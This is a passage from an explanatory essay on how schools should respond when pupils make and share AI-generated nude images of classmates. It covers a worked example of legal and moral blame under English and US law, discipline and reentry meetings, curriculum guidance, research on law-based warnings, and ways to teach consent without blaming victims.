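The school was entitled to respond to the girl's violence, since pupils may not hit people even when they have good reason to be angry. But she had gone to adults first and they had not helped, and a fair penalty would have taken that into account. The staff also seem to have thought they had nothing to act on unless they found a picture. They could have kept the pupils apart on the bus, called the boys' parents and continued asking questions without one.

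Pfefferkorn suggests several reasons for such failures, including unclear law, ignorance of the law and a wish to hide the matter. Hiding it usually backfires, because a school that mishandles a case loses the trust of the other families too.

### One maker, two friends and twelve recipients

Suppose Adam, who is 15 and goes to school in England, makes a synthetic nude of each of three classmates, Ella, Fay and Grace, who are also 15. He sends all three pictures to his friends Ben and Carl. Ben forwards the picture of Ella to twelve other pupils. Carl sends back a laughing emoji, keeps the pictures and tells nobody. Of the twelve, eight delete the picture that evening, three keep it, and one, Dina, goes straight to a teacher.

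Before anyone deleted anything, there were 21 copies on 15 phones. Adam, Ben and Carl had nine of them, and twelve other pupils had one each. Three pupils had the pictures of Fay and Grace, while fifteen had made or received the picture of Ella, twelve of them because of Ben.

| Pupil | English law | Moral wrong | Reasonable school response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Making, possessing and distributing indecent images of three children | Wronged all three girls, and shares the blame for what Ben did | Police referral, suspension, and work on consent before he returns |
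| Ben | Possessing three images and distributing one | Wronged Ella gravely, and Fay and Grace by keeping their pictures | Police referral and a similar suspension |
| Carl | Possessing three images | Wronged all three girls by keeping the pictures, and encouraged Adam | A shorter suspension or detention, and a meeting with his parents |
| Three who kept the picture | Possessing one image | Wronged Ella, though much less than Ben did | A warning, and deletion once the police agree |
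| Eight who deleted it | A defence, if they hadn't asked for it and didn't keep it long | Little or none, though one of them could have told somebody | A conversation about what to do next time |
| Dina | Probably the same defence | None | Thanks, and protection from retaliation |

Adam and Ben are both culprits. Adam started it and wronged more people, but Ben increased the number of people who had Ella's picture from three to fifteen, and he could have chosen not to send it. A school could reasonably give them the same suspension for different reasons, and it should explain those reasons to each of them so that Ben doesn't think he was punished for knowing Adam.

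Some legal distinctions have little to do with blame. In the United States, a person who promptly destroys or reports child sexual abuse material has a defence to the federal possession charge only if he had fewer than three images. If these pictures met the federal definition, any of the twelve recipients who promptly destroyed or reported Ella's picture could use that defence. Carl couldn't have used it even if he had deleted everything at once, because Adam happened to send him three.

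Suppose Ella had turned 18 the week before, and looks 18 in the picture. Under English law, Adam faces a far lower maximum sentence for making her image. Carl and the three who kept her picture no longer commit any crime by having it. Ben's forwarding is still an offence, but under the law on images of adults. Ella's complaint against each of them is the same as before her birthday. A school that based its punishments on the statute would punish nobody for keeping her picture, and would have trouble explaining why to her.

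### After the punishment

Adam will probably come back to the same school as the girls. Jeff Wardle, the principal of Buffalo Grove, holds what he calls "reentry meetings", in which a suspended student and those he hurt talk before they share a classroom again. Such a meeting may help Adam see what he did and reassure Ella that he won't do it again. It can also pressure her to forgive him so that everyone else can move on. She should be free to refuse, or to send a written statement, without the school treating this as a lack of goodwill. Fay may want the meeting even if Ella doesn't.

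The school should also offer Adam help. He may have shown off once, or he may have been making such pictures for a year, and a counsellor is more likely than a disciplinary panel to find out which. In the 2024 survey, 29% of the teachers who knew of an incident said a student caught sharing had received counselling, and 18% said the school had used restorative justice. If the school has only one counsellor, Ella's needs should come first.

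### What lessons cover

Since September 2026, England's statutory guidance on relationships and sex education has covered synthetic images. Secondary pupils should learn that it is a crime to generate, keep or forward a sexual image of someone under 18, even if it is made with AI. For images of adults, the guidance focuses mainly on sharing without consent. The government published it in July 2025, before the offence of creating an image of an adult took effect, so teachers should teach that offence too. Otherwise a pupil might conclude that he can lawfully make a picture of his chemistry teacher if he keeps it to himself.

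Australia's national curriculum includes consent from the first year of school to Year 10, while the United States has no national curriculum. Education Week (2024) said American lessons should explain what a deepfake is, why creating one does harm, what can happen to students who make or share one, and whom to tell. In the 2024 survey by Laird and colleagues, only 13% of students said their school had explained that sharing a synthetic sexual image harms the person shown, and 20% said it had made the punishment clear.

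Lessons that mention only sharing deepfake nudes would miss some of the young people who make them. In Thorn's survey, 27% of those who admitted creating such images had kept them to themselves (Education Week, 2025). Only about two dozen people admitted creating them, so the true share could be very different, but it is unlikely to be zero.

One objection to any lesson is that it might lead some pupils to try an app they had never heard of, a risk Pfefferkorn takes seriously. A teacher can reduce this risk by discussing the act without naming or showing a tool. The risk also matters less in a school where pupils have already seen advertisements for the apps.

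### Warnings based on the law alone

Schools began warning pupils about sexting, the sending of sexual messages and pictures, more than fifteen years ago. Many of these warnings relied on the law and frightening stories. The psychologist Nicola Döring examined ten online campaigns in 2014 and found that they mostly told teenagers to abstain and tended to blame girls whose pictures had leaked.

Legal warnings may deter some people. In a survey of 175 American undergraduates published in 2014, Heidi Strohmaier and colleagues found that 61% hadn't known that sexting by minors could count as child pornography. About 59% said that knowing this would have or probably would have deterred them. But they were guessing how they would have acted when they were younger, and may have overestimated how sensible they would have been.

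A trial in New York gives better evidence, although it concerned sexual harassment and dating violence rather than images. Bruce Taylor, Nan Stein and colleagues randomly assigned 30 middle schools to one of four groups. One group taught six lessons, which covered laws and penalties as well as healthy relationships. Another changed how the school was run, with posters, more staff where pupils felt unsafe, and orders for one pupil to stay away from another. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The changes to the school reduced harassment with or without the lessons, but the lessons alone did not. This suggests that a school is unlikely to achieve much by holding one assembly on deepfakes without changing its procedures.

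Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial of a programme against synthetic sexual images. Pfefferkorn listed the effectiveness of such training among the questions researchers had yet to answer. Schools that buy a programme should therefore be sceptical of any claim that it works, and ask whether anyone measured what pupils did afterwards or only whether they enjoyed the session.

Even without a trial, there are reasons not to rely on the law alone. Many pupils already know it. In the Brazilian survey, 62% of the boys were certain that creating such an image without consent is a crime, and 62 of the 501 boys said they had made one. The published figures don't show how many of those 62 knew it was a crime, so they can't prove that knowing the law failed to stop them. A warning about child pornography may also lead a girl who once sent a real picture of herself to hide what has happened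 to her. A pupil who learns only that it's illegal has no reason to hold back in a case the law doesn't cover.

### Teaching consent without blaming anyone

A teacher can instead have pupils answer two questions about each case, whether it breaks the law here and whether it wrongs someone, and give reasons for each answer separately. Good cases are those where the answers may differ:

- A boy falsely tells a classmate that he has made a nude picture of her.
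- A pupil keeps a synthetic image of an adult teacher that a friend sent him.
- Someone edits a classmate's photograph to put her in a bikini and posts it as a joke.
- Two friends see an image of a third, say nothing and delete it.

Pupils can look up whether an image breaks the law, and the teacher should correct them if they get it wrong. To judge whether it is morally wrong, they have to say what the person in the picture would object to and why. Some will say that nobody is hurt because the image isn't real. In Thorn's survey, 9% of young people thought deepfakes do no harm, and this was the main reason they gave. A teacher can ask these pupils whether they would mind if everyone on their bus had seen such a picture of them and knew it was fake.

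Online safety lessons usually focus on what the girl could have done differently. With synthetic images, she could have done almost nothing short of never letting anyone photograph her. Laird and colleagues warn staff against questions such as why a student took or sent a picture of herself. Even kind advice to make an account private can sound like blame right after the story of a girl whose picture was stolen. That advice is useful, but it belongs in a different lesson. This one should focus on what the maker and the people he sent the image to decided to do. Children of the Digital Age makes the main point that having an ordinary photograph of someone doesn't give you permission to misuse it.

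Varying who appears in the examples also helps. If every example has a boy making a picture of a girl, boys may feel accused before they have done anything, and a boy who is a target may think nobody will take him seriously. But a teacher shouldn't pretend the sexes are affected equally. In the 17 Brazilian school incidents that SaferNet documented, there were at least 222 victims, all of them women or girls.

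Friends are often the only people who can stop an image from spreading. Wardle wants students to be brave enough to say, "Hey, we don't do that here." That is hard for a 14-year-old to say to a popular boy, so a lesson should also offer easier options, such as not replying, leaving the chat or telling an adult privately. Students also need to know who that adult is and where to find them. Only 15% of the American students surveyed in 2024 said their school had told them whom to go to.
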